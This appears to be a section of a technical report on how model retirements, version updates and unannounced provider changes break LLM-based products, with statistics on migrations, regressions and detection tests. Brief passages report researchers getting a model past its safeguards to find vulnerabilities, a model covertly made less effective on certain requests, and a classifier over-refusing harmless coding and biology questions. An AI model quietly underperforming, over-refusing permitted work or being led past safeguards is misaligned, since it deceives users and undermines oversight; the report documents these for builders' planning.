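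The notice periods in the table can also be longer than what builders had when they made their plans. OpenAI first scheduled the GPT-4o realtime preview to shut down on 24 March 2026, after 190 days, and later postponed it to 7 May. The 234 days in the table include that extension.

Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026. Kim found that developers moved away from it at a steady rate of roughly 23 to 29 commits a week from February to July, with no rush around either date. By contrast, developers committed 25 times the usual weekly number of fixes in the week after some of Anthropic's retirements. Developers seem not to have treated Google's movable date as a deadline or an emergency, though Kim can't tell whether Google shut the model down gradually or fewer of these projects relied on it.

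Longer notice probably helps because it gives builders more time, but how much it helps is uncertain. Many projects are late even with six months' notice.

### Failures that nobody saw

A request to a retired Claude model returns a "not found" error. If the software passes the error on, the feature stops working and somebody complains. Many programs catch errors from outside services so that users don't see a crash, and in some of Kim's cases this hid the shutdown. Applications instead showed an apologetic chat message, returned an empty result or switched to demonstration mode, and one that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" for every picture.

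The two researchers found hidden failures in 14 of 180 genuine migrations, or about 8%. With so small a sample, the true share could easily be 4% or 12%, and the count misses failures that developers never discovered, since those led to no commit. One developer reported that an analysis feature had been failing unnoticed in production for weeks after Gemini 2.0 Flash shut down.

If the hospital tool's error handler returned zero when the model didn't answer, the nurse would see zero as the number of HIV-positive patients admitted last month. An error page would be much safer. Kim recommends that the code around a model call show a clear error when the call fails. A builder can test this before any shutdown by calling a model name that doesn't exist and checking what the user sees.

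Changing the model name doesn't always fix the failure. Some replacement models rejected the old settings for temperature or maximum answer length, and 7.5% of commits mentioned changes of this kind.

Some applications also broke because their developers had fixed a dated snapshot to keep the model's behaviour the same, and that snapshot was then retired. Both researchers identified this cause in 6 of the 118 genuine migrations on which they agreed, so it seems fairly uncommon. A fixed snapshot is still a sensible choice if someone keeps track of its shutdown date.

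### A small fix that nobody made in time

Kim reports that 94% of migrations changed source code, while 6% changed only configuration files or documentation, and concludes that applications usually have the model's name written directly into their code. This may overstate the problem a little, because some projects keep all their settings in one source file, which is nearly as easy to update as a configuration file. But in 26% of migrations the name had to change in three or more files, and missing one leaves part of the application broken.

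Most of the applications only sent prompts, and their median migration touched two files and added six lines. Putting the model's name in a single setting outside the code makes the change quicker, but it was already quick. Developers who were weeks late with such a small change were probably not short of time. More likely, they didn't know about the shutdown or hadn't made anyone responsible for the migration.

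Emails about model retirements don't always reach the right person. OpenAI and Anthropic email customers who are actively using a model, but Kim points out that the account may belong to a contractor who has left. Several developers learned that a model had been retired when they got an error. Anthropic tells customers who use Claude through a cloud platform to check the retirement dates themselves instead of relying on an email.

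Builders can automate the check. OpenAI's API returns a `shutdown_date` for a model that has one, and Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model and API key, so they can see which software still calls an old model. Kim suggests a test that compares the model names in a project with the providers' lists and blocks new releases when a shutdown date is near. Kim thinks this would have prevented most of the late migrations, but nobody has tried it on these projects, and it would do little for a project that no longer makes releases.

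Such a test also wouldn't find model names stored outside the code. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) explains that many website plugins save the chosen model in a database, so the owner has to search there as well. Make, an automation company, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using two retired Claude models would fail until they selected another. People who build such workflows may never make a commit, so Kim's figures don't include them. They also leave out commercial products with private code, like Tursio's. Those companies may have staff who watch for shutdowns, but Kim's data can't show whether they migrate earlier.

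### Gateways and fine-tuned models

A common precaution is a gateway, software that routes a product's requests to one or more model providers. It lets a builder switch models or providers without changing every part of the product that calls a model. Only 3% of the migrations were in code that already used a gateway, and developers added one in another 4%.

Kim concludes that a gateway makes the fix smaller but not earlier. Of the migrations with an existing gateway, 70% were late, compared with 72% without one, which supports the second point. A gateway passes on whatever model name the builder gives it, so a retired name still fails, and someone has to notice the shutdown date.

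The evidence that a gateway makes fixes smaller is weak. The median fix touched 4 files and added 20 lines in projects that already had a gateway, compared with 2 files and 8 lines in projects without one. Fixes with a gateway were smaller only than those in more complex applications, such as agents that call other software, where the median fix added 63 lines. The projects with gateways may have been larger, so the data don't show that a gateway makes fixes larger either.

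Kim's method could also miss the cases where a gateway helped most. A builder may change the model in the gateway's own settings, or the gateway may switch to a second model when the first fails, and neither leaves a commit. The automatic rule for detecting gateways found only 42% of those the two researchers identified. A gateway that switches models automatically can keep a product running through a shutdown, but users may then get answers from a model that the builder has never tested on their questions.

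Fine-tuned models took the most work to replace. The median migration touched 14 files and added 693 lines, more than a hundred times as many as in an application that only sent prompts. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of one particular model and can't be transferred to its successor, so when the provider retires the base model, the builder has to prepare the training examples again, train a new model and evaluate it. Only 62 of the migrations involved fine-tuning, and the figure in the hand-checked sample was lower, at several hundred lines at most, but that is still far more than changing a model name requires.

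Some of these builders had reason to think their models would last. In August 2024 OpenAI said that ending new training on two older models, `babbage-002` and `davinci-002`, would not affect models customers had already trained from them, but it shut down those customer-trained models in October 2026. From 6 January 2027, OpenAI will also stop its remaining self-serve customers from starting new fine-tuning jobs. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working eight days later, and their owners will not be able to train replacements through that service.

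Fine-tuning also makes it harder to leave a provider, but few builders left even when it would have been easy. Among the 2,236 migrations whose messages named a new model, only 8% changed provider, and another 16% added a second provider while keeping the first. Builders whose applications had broken were no more likely to leave. Kim argues that providers therefore have little to lose by giving longer notice, though the low rate of switching might equally mean that they have little commercial reason to do so.

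Few developers recorded testing the new model. An evaluation or regression tests were mentioned in 4.5% of the commit messages, and about 11% of the commits added a check to the code. Only 8% changed prompts, which was most of the work in Tursio's migrations. Some developers may have tested by hand without saying so, but most changed the model's name without adding a way to find out which answers had changed.

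## GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol: better on average, worse on some tasks

Most of the developers in Kim's study replaced a retired model without recording any test of the new one. That would do little harm if newer models were at least as good as older ones at everything. To test this, Xu and Wu (*What Aggregate Scores Miss*, 2026) asked each of three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same 900 test questions, 50 times per question, for a total of 135,000 answers. They changed only the model name in the request.

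The questions came from three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. SuperGPQA supplied 500 graduate-level knowledge questions, and Omni-MATH supplied 100 hard olympiad problems. IFBench supplied 300 prompts that test whether a model follows exact instructions about its answer, such as a word count or a fixed template. Xu and Wu used each benchmark to compare the models on three migrations, for nine comparisons in total: GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 to Sol, and GPT-5.4 directly to Sol.

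### Why one answer is not enough

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Suppose the old model answers a question correctly 90% of the time and the new one only 60%. A builder who asks each model once will see a right answer turn wrong in 36% of such tests (0.9 × 0.4). The two models will seem equal in 58%, and the new one will seem better in 6%. Asking only once can also cause false alarms. If both models are right 90% of the time, 9% of tests will still show a right answer turning wrong.

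Xu and Wu checked this on their own data by picking one of the 50 answers at random for each question and model. Across the nine comparisons, the full set of answers showed 202 reliable declines. Of these, 87 also appeared as declines in the single answers, 105 did not show up, and 10 looked like improvements. Only half of the apparent declines in the single answers were reliable.

Setting the temperature to zero, the least random setting, doesn't solve the problem. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) asked small open-weight models each question ten times and compared the results with a single answer at temperature zero. For the pair of models checked, the single answer missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it showed were not reliable. A temperature of zero shows a model's most likely answer but not how often it would give a different one. The three OpenAI models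 don't accept a temperature setting anyway.

### Two questions worked by hand

Suppose GPT-5.5 answers each of two questions correctly 45 times out of 50, while Sol answers the first correctly 30 times and the second 40 times. Sol's raw score is lower on both, but Xu and Wu's rules classify the two drops differently.

Their rules begin with Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance would produce a result at least as uneven as the one observed. On the first question, the two models gave 75 right answers out of 100. If the models were equally good, those 75 would be split at random between the two groups of 50 answers, and a split at least as uneven as 45 and 30 would occur about one time in a thousand (p ≈ 0.001). On the second question, with 85 right answers, a split at least as uneven as 45 and 40 would occur about one time in four (p ≈ 0.26).

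With 500 questions, a cut-off of 0.05 could flag about 25 by chance even if nothing had changed. Xu and Wu use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which lowers the cut-off so that chance accounts for no more than about 5% of the flagged questions. The new cut-off is 0.05 multiplied by the share of questions flagged, which is roughly 0.006 to 0.013 in the nine comparisons. The first question is flagged and the second isn't.

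A question must also change by at least 20 percentage points. The first question fell 30 points, from 90% to 60%, so it counts as reliably regressed.

The second question fell by 10 points and failed both tests, but that doesn't prove that it stayed the same. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for its change is

−0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/50 + 0.8 × 0.2/50) = −0.10 ± 0.14

or anything from a loss of 24 points to a gain of 4. Xu and Wu call a question practically equivalent only if the whole interval lies within 20 points of zero. This one extends past −20, so they would class it as inconclusive. The rules are fairly cautious. Even a fall from 45 to 35, exactly 20 points, has a p-value of about 0.02 and would not pass the corrected cut-off in any of the nine comparisons.

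As a final check, Xu and Wu pooled both models' answers to each question, shuffled the labels saying which model gave which answer, and reran the whole procedure. They did this 1,000 times for each comparison, and at least 95% of the runs flagged nothing. That is reassuring about the procedure, but the correction nearly guarantees it when no question has really changed. Up to about 23 of the 457 reliable changes could still be due to chance. Shuffling also can't separate a change of model from a change in OpenAI's servers, because Xu and Wu finished collecting one model's answers before starting on the next.

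### Gains and losses in all nine comparisons

| Migration | Benchmark | Change in average score (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
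| GPT-5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Every comparison includes both reliable gains and reliable losses. In the six where the average rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% of questions got worse. The highest figure comes from IFBench, where 25 of the 300 prompts became less reliable. Where the average fell, up to 10.7% of questions improved.

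The average score can also rise while the score falls in the one subject a builder cares about. SuperGPQA scores rose by 2.3 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but scores on its 57 medical questions fell from 71.3% to 68.1%, then rose to 74.4% with Sol. With so few questions, the drop could be due to chance, but a builder in health care would still want to know about it before switching.

Skipping a version can spare customers some disruption. On the maths problems, 23% of items changed reliably from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and 24% from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but only 15% changed between GPT-5.4 and Sol, because the second update undid some changes from the first. But a builder who skips a version stays on the old model longer, which brings them closer to its shutdown date.

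### Right content in the wrong format

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) defines two scores for IFBench. The strict score checks a model's answer exactly as written. The loose score checks it again after removing the first or last line and some font marks, such as the asterisks that make text bold. An answer that otherwise follows the instruction but opens with "Here is the list you asked for:" can fail the strict check and pass the loose one.

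The strict score fell from 64.6% for GPT-5.5 to 60.7% for Sol, while the loose score stayed at about 69.7%, falling by only 0.04 points. Answers that failed on format alone rose from 771 to 1,352 out of 15,000, while answers that were wrong in substance rose only from 4,528 to 4,534. Nearly all of the drop in the strict score therefore came from how Sol formatted its answers. Xu and Wu report item-by-item results only for the strict score, so some prompts may have improved and others worsened under loose scoring too.

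A person would hardly notice an extra opening line in an answer, but it can break software. If the hospital tool passes the model's answer straight to the database, a query that begins with "Here is the SQL:" causes an error. The builder can write code to strip such additions, which is much easier than correcting a wrong answer, but must first know which additions to expect. Copying the loose rule would be risky, because removing the first line of a data table could delete its column names.

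OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.5* flags products that need answers in a strict format but have no stated format or parser check. *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* warns against changing only the model's name, and recommends running the old and new models on the same prompt and comparing them on measures such as how often the parser succeeds.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Tursio's engineers found that GPT-4 had been filling gaps in their instructions, and that its successors filled them differently. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how common this is. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for products that explained code, gave travel advice or described goods for sale. They wrote prompts that stated only some of these and checked automatically which requirements the answers met.

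The models met 41% of the unstated requirements almost every time, so a builder could easily think a prompt was complete when the model was filling in part of it. Updates made this behavior less reliable. Across successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, results got worse in 22.9% of cases. Scores fell by more than 20 points on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write answers that were easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for them.

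Putting every requirement in the prompt doesn't fully solve the problem, because models can miss more of them when there are many. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 met 98.7% of requirements on average when each requirement was given alone, but with 19 in a single prompt the rate fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. Yang and colleagues suggest keeping a full list of requirements outside the prompt, testing all of them on each new model, and including in the prompt only those the model doesn't meet without being told.

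Newer models probably handle long prompts better, but their default formatting can cause problems. OpenAI has since replaced the GPT-5.6 family with GPT-6, and *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following longer instructions. It also warns that Astra tends to use lists, tables and Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. A product that needs plain text, and has never had to ask for it, could break on such a model.

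### The same problem since 2023

In 2023, researchers were already finding that updates to hosted models could make some results worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, and Cacioli recounts that the model's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, studied the problem from a developer's perspective. They tested four prompts for classifying online comments as toxic or non-toxic on five models that OpenAI released between March 2022 and September 2023.

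Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and update. Of the individual predictions, 10.9% went from right to wrong, and even when average accuracy improved, at least one previously correct prediction nearly always became wrong. The best prompt also changed. A prompt with detailed instructions was 93.8% accurate on `text-davinci-003`, slightly ahead of one with two worked examples. On the replacement OpenAI offered, accuracy fell to 73.3% with the detailed instructions and 82.0% with the examples.

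Ma and colleagues argued that ordinary regression testing doesn't suit such models. In ordinary software, one failed test usually means a bug, but a model update will always break a few answers, and the same model may answer differently the next time. They proposed testing groups of similar cases and raising an alarm when a group's score falls by more than a set amount. In one of their datasets, 90% of the regressions were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the dataset, so a builder who looked only at the overall score could have missed where the model got worse. Collecting 50 answers per question, as Xu and Wu did, allows single items to be tested despite the randomness, but it costs much more.

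The problem persists with stronger models. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, October 2026) tested how closely successive models agreed with people when grading a text passage's relevance to a search query. With a simple prompt, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement from 55.8% to 35.6% on one set of queries and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another. With a second prompt, which broke the grading into specific questions, the same update raised agreement.

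Yu and colleagues report that, with the simple prompt, that update lost 28.0% of the old model's correct grades. That can't be quite right, because the old model scored near 58%, so losing 28% of its correct grades would lower agreement by at most about 16 points, and agreement fell by more than 20. The figure does fit as a share of all the grades, in which case the new model got nearly half of the old one's correct grades wrong. On the same measure, moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash lost only 2.3%, so some updates are fairly safe for this task, but a builder can't tell which ones from the version number.

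### The case for upgrading

Across their nine comparisons, Xu and Wu class 69% of the results on individual questions as practically equivalent, 14% as inconclusive, 9% as reliably better and 7% as reliably worse. Newer models can also be cheaper to run. GPT-5.5 used about half as many tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for) as GPT-5.4 on the maths problems, although Sol used 36% more than GPT-5.5 on IFBench. OpenAI, which sells the models, reports that Sol on a low reasoning setting beat GPT-5.5 on a high one in a test of agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps). OpenAI's customer story *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026) reports that the data company Databricks measured 46% fewer errors with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4 on its test of business documents. The Databricks result fits the gains Xu and Wu found from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but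 they found lower averages on two of the three benchmarks from GPT-5.5 to Sol.

A builder who stays on an old model misses any gains from the new one. Going back to an older model can also introduce errors. Yu and colleagues found that replacing Llama 3.1 with the older Llama 3 changed 21.8% of grades from right to wrong and 6.7% from wrong to right.

Tests that change only the model's name may also understate how well the new model can perform. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*, OpenAI tells developers to start again with the shortest prompt that works and add to it only as needed. Tursio's scores recovered after a prompt rewrite, which supports the general point. But Xu and Wu's prompts for knowledge and maths questions were already minimal, so old instructions probably explain little of the loss there. Their results are a reasonable guide to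 what happens when a builder changes only the model's name.

### How much a benchmark resembles a product

Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, because questions that every model always gets right can't reveal a change. They rejected several popular tests for this reason. In a product that mostly receives easy requests, a smaller share of answers should therefore change than these results suggest.

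The resemblance also varies by prompt. Some IFBench prompts require output that real software needs, such as comma-separated data with named columns, a fixed template, or one option from a list with no explanation. Others require words whose lengths are all prime numbers, or a story in 26 alphabetical sentences. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of their instructions may seem contrived. Xu and Wu have published all their answers, so a builder can look only at the prompts that resemble the product's own.

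Toloka, a company that sells model evaluations, also found a decline in tests closer to business use. For *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, it gave the models 711 office tasks, such as handling a refund, ran each task five times, and checked whether the database ended up in exactly the right state. Sol scored 3.7 points below GPT-5.5 on the medium reasoning setting and 4.0 points below on a higher one, whereas GPT-5.5 had scored 3.0 points above GPT-5.4. In one case a GPT-5.6 model correctly worked out a refund of $662 and then paid $697. Toloka ran GPT-5.5 in April and May and GPT-5.6 in July, and says it can't rule out a hidden change in OpenAI's servers. All eleven other upgrades it examined, from seven companies, improved the score on the same tasks.

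*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tests ways to predict which answers an update will break. It uses open-weight models and signals such as the new model's confidence or how far its probabilities have moved from the old model's. No signal worked best for every task and update, and most need access to a model's internal numbers, which providers of closed models don't give. The paper also tests sending risky questions back to the old model, but a builder can do that only until the provider shuts down the old model.

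That leaves testing on the product's own questions while both models are available. Fifty answers to each of 110 questions, the size of Tursio's testbed, would take 11,000 requests for two models. Collecting fewer answers saves money but misses more changes. With three per model, Fisher's test can't detect any change, because even a fall from three right to none has a p-value of 0.1. With five, only a fall from five right to none gets below 0.01. A sensible compromise is to ask every question five times, then collect 50 new answers for the questions whose answers seem to have changed and for those where an error would do the most harm. Choosing between several possible replacements takes more than this, as in Verint's migration, described below.

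## Changes without notice: Anthropic's faults in 2025 and the withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The migrations described so far began with an announcement, which gave builders time to compare the old model with the new one. Other changes come without notice, and sometimes the provider doesn't know it has made them. In August 2025 several Claude models began giving worse answers because of faults on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic took until mid-September to find and repair them all. In June 2026 it had to withdraw two models within hours of a government order.

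### Three overlapping faults

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It sells access directly and through Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. In its postmortem, Anthropic describes three faults.

| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 | What users could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August, main fix on 4 September | Worse answers, repeatedly for some users |
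| Corrupted output | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters, broken code |
| Faulty sampling step | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Late August to 4 September, or 12 September for Opus 3 | Odd word choices that came and went |

The routing fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a coming version with a much larger context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong servers, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

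The corruption fault came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear, so an answer in English could have a Thai greeting in the middle. In the hospital tool, stray characters like these would usually make the database reject the query, and the builder can at least see that error.

The sampling fault was harder to trace. In December 2024 Anthropic had found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable next token. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit ones, so they could rank different tokens highest. Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it when it rewrote the code in August 2025, believing it had fixed the cause. The rewrite exposed an error in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut returned wrong results only for certain model configurations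 and certain numbers of requests handled together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

### Why Anthropic's checks missed them

Before releasing a change to its servers, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests and tried the change on a small group of users. The benchmarks didn't show the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, which made it harder to find examples of the faults. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters and said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use.

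Anthropic said on 12 September that it had dealt with the causes of the faults, according to *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report on its status page. It published a postmortem explaining them by 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began.

A fixed snapshot would not have protected a builder, because these faults were in the servers and software that run the model, not in its weights. The repair could also change answers slightly. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact method and said a few users might want to adjust top-p, a setting that limits the model to the most probable words.

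The same model could perform differently depending on how a builder reached it. Neither the corruption fault nor the sampling fault affected Bedrock or Vertex AI. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. A builder who sent the same test prompts to Anthropic directly and through a reseller might have seen that only the direct route had got worse.

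Anthropic had similar trouble in spring 2026, this time in the software around the model. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes caused the complaints about Claude Code's quality. In March it lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, and later shipped a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. In April it told the model to keep final answers under about 100 words, which made its code worse. That instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop. The API was unaffected, but the changes reached Anthropic's Agent SDK, a package for building agents. Using more of a provider's software therefore exposes a product to more changes that its builders didn't make.

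### When an alias moves

Moving aliases are easier to guard against, because the builder can use a fixed name instead. In October 2025 Anthropic wrote that it usually moved its aliases within a week of releasing a new snapshot, and recommended dated names for products in use. A builder who noticed the release therefore usually had a week at most to test the new snapshot before the alias moved. From the 4.6 generation onwards, each model name refers to a fixed snapshot.

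Google gives developers less time to test new versions. It says its auto-updated aliases for Gemini models switch to each new stable version on release. According to the copy of Google's changelog at Tech Dev Notes (2026), Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026 and pointed `gemini-flash-latest` to it the same day. Google usually emails developers beforehand, but they could not have tested the stable version in advance. A fixed model name is also less dependable at Google than at Anthropic, because Google reroutes requests for some deprecated models.

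### Safeguards that change which model answers

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer flagged requests, that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that users would be told each time. Separate classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic set the biology and chemistry classifier broadly enough to flag most requests on those subjects. The 5% figure is an average over all users, so the share of affected sessions could have been much higher in a product for medical researchers.

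This automatic switch applied in Anthropic's own apps, where Constellation Research quotes the company as promising a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Builders calling the API had to set up the switch themselves. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* told them that a declined request returns the usual web code for success, with the field `stop_reason: "refusal"`. A tool that checks only for errors would treat the refusal as an answer. If the model declined before writing anything, the nurse would see a blank answer.

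According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a builder can now ask the API to retry a declined request on up to three named models, or accept Anthropic's default choice, which depends on the kind of refusal and which Anthropic can change. The default saves work, but only a named list ensures that any fallback answer comes from a model the builder has tested. After one refusal, the API may send the rest of the conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. The response always names the model that answered.

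Anthropic at first deliberately hid one of Fable 5's safeguards from users. It wrote in the system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards, that it would, without telling the user, make the model less effective on requests about developing frontier AI models. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes the outcry that followed. Two days after the launch, Anthropic apologised in a statement to Fortune (2026) and agreed to make the safeguard visible. Few products outside AI research would have triggered the safeguard, but a builder counting refusals would have missed it because the model didn't refuse.

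OpenAI also switched models before its notices were fully in place. In early 2026 it rerouted some requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, when it suspected misuse. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, only a test version of its command-line tool notified users then, and other versions were to follow within days. In a Hacker News thread, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a user whose tool had slowed down checked its logs and found the older model's name in the response.

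### How a builder can detect a silent change

The simplest check is therefore to record the model name and stop reason from every response and raise an alarm if either is unexpected. This catches an openly reported substitution or refusal, but would not have caught the 2025 faults, when the right model was running badly.

To find those, the builder has to look at the answers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) recommends test sets of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run on every change, and suggests applying the same format checks to live traffic. Running the set daily, even when the builder has changed nothing, can reveal a change on the provider's side.

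Suppose the hospital tool runs 200 fixed questions a day and normally fails about ten (5%). The builder sets an alarm at 20 failures, which chance alone would trigger about once a year. If 16% of requests go to the wrong server and half of those fail, the overall failure rate is 0.84 × 5% + 0.16 × 50% = 12.2%.

| Share of requests misrouted | Failure rate | Expected failures in 200 | Chance of an alarm that day |
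|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 10 | 0.3% |
| 0.8%, as in most of August 2025 | 5.4% | 11 | 0.6% |
| 16%, as in the worst hour | 12.2% | 24 | 86% |

The test would probably catch the worst hour, but only if it ran during that hour, so the builder should spread the questions over the day. It would almost certainly miss the earlier stage, because reliably detecting a rise from 5.0% to 5.4% would take roughly 29,000 questions.

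Live traffic is better than the 200 test questions for catching rare faults that are easy to recognise. If the tool answers 5,000 questions a day and one answer in 1,000 contains a stray Thai character, the builder would find about five a day where there are normally none. The test questions would produce about one every five days. The builder can also count refusals, queries that the database rejects and answers the parser can't read, though a change in what users ask can also change these counts.

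Chishti and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each kind of risk, such as a pass rate above 95% for code that uses a database and 100% for correct formatting. They chose the thresholds by intuition and acknowledge that strict ones can cause many false alarms. For example, a tool that formats 99.9% of its answers correctly would miss the 100% threshold on 18% of days if it were tested on 200 questions a day.

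Another method uses prompts with many acceptable answers to check whether the answers still seem to come from the same model, without judging whether they are right. Suppose a builder asks a model to name a fruit 100 times, and it answers "apple" 70 times, "mango" 20 times and something else 10 times. A month later the counts are 45, 40 and 15. A chi-squared test, which measures how far two sets of counts differ, gives 13.1, and a difference that large would occur by chance only about once in 700 tries. A builder who already has counts from other models can see which ones the new counts resemble. A result like this shows that something has changed, but the cause could be a new model, a different sampling step or a new classifier. The tool's SQL may still be as good as before.

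### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and, for selected cybersecurity organisations, Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, it received a US government export control order that barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the country. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for all customers. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

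The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic later tested several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Officials had earlier tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, but customers got no notice.

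Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, but this withdrawal was not a retirement. A stronger promise in a contract would hardly have helped, because a provider can't lawfully keep offering a model that its government has ordered it to withdraw. A customer might negotiate a refund or the right to leave, but neither would keep its product running. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. A hospital would be better placed than the provider to make these checks, because it knows who its staff are and the provider normally sees only the hospital's account.

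The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms the next day. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, puts the model's suspension at 19 days. Customers who bought access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Mythos 5 had already returned for some US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June.

Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, so Opus 4.8 was the obvious substitute, though Anthropic's two statements gave no figures for what customers used instead. The disruption was probably limited for careful builders, since few would have moved an important product to a model in its first three days. Any who had could return to their previous model if they had kept its prompts and settings.

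Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a news article on the episode, reports complaints of restricted coding tasks and blocked answers to basic biology questions. The model's name was unchanged, but a builder who had tested it in June needed to test it again in July.

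The government could issue such an order again. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that in early August the administration finalised its "voluntary framework" for frontier models but declined to publish it, so builders cannot judge which models are at risk. The newest and most capable models seem most exposed, since OpenAI also had to give the government a preview before it released GPT-5.6 widely. A *Harvard Law Review* essay questions how well export control law fits an order against a hosted model. Even if a court shared those doubts, it would probably rule too late to help a product that had already stopped working.

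### Preparing an emergency fallback

A builder can prepare for a sudden loss by choosing a second model in advance. Which substitute works depends on what has failed.

| Event | Same model through another cloud | Another model from the same provider | A model from another provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's server faults, 2025 | Mostly worked | Some were also faulty | Unaffected |
| OpenAI's capacity failure, March 2026 | Unclear | Several were also affected | Unaffected |
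| Withdrawal of Fable 5, June 2026 | Also withdrawn | Worked | Unaffected |

The March failure lasted about half an hour. OpenAI (2026) explains that an internal scheduling system ran too many queued actions at once, which reduced the capacity of several models. At the same time, about 30% of requests for one OpenAI model failed in Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant, according to GitHub's *Some OpenAI models degraded in Copilot* (2026). Copilot's other models kept working, so users could switch to them.

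A second provider gives the widest protection, but it is more work to maintain. The prompts may need rewriting, and the contract and privacy terms have to be in place before an emergency. For example, a hospital that requires zero data retention could not fall back to Fable 5, because Anthropic keeps all traffic on models of that class for 30 days.

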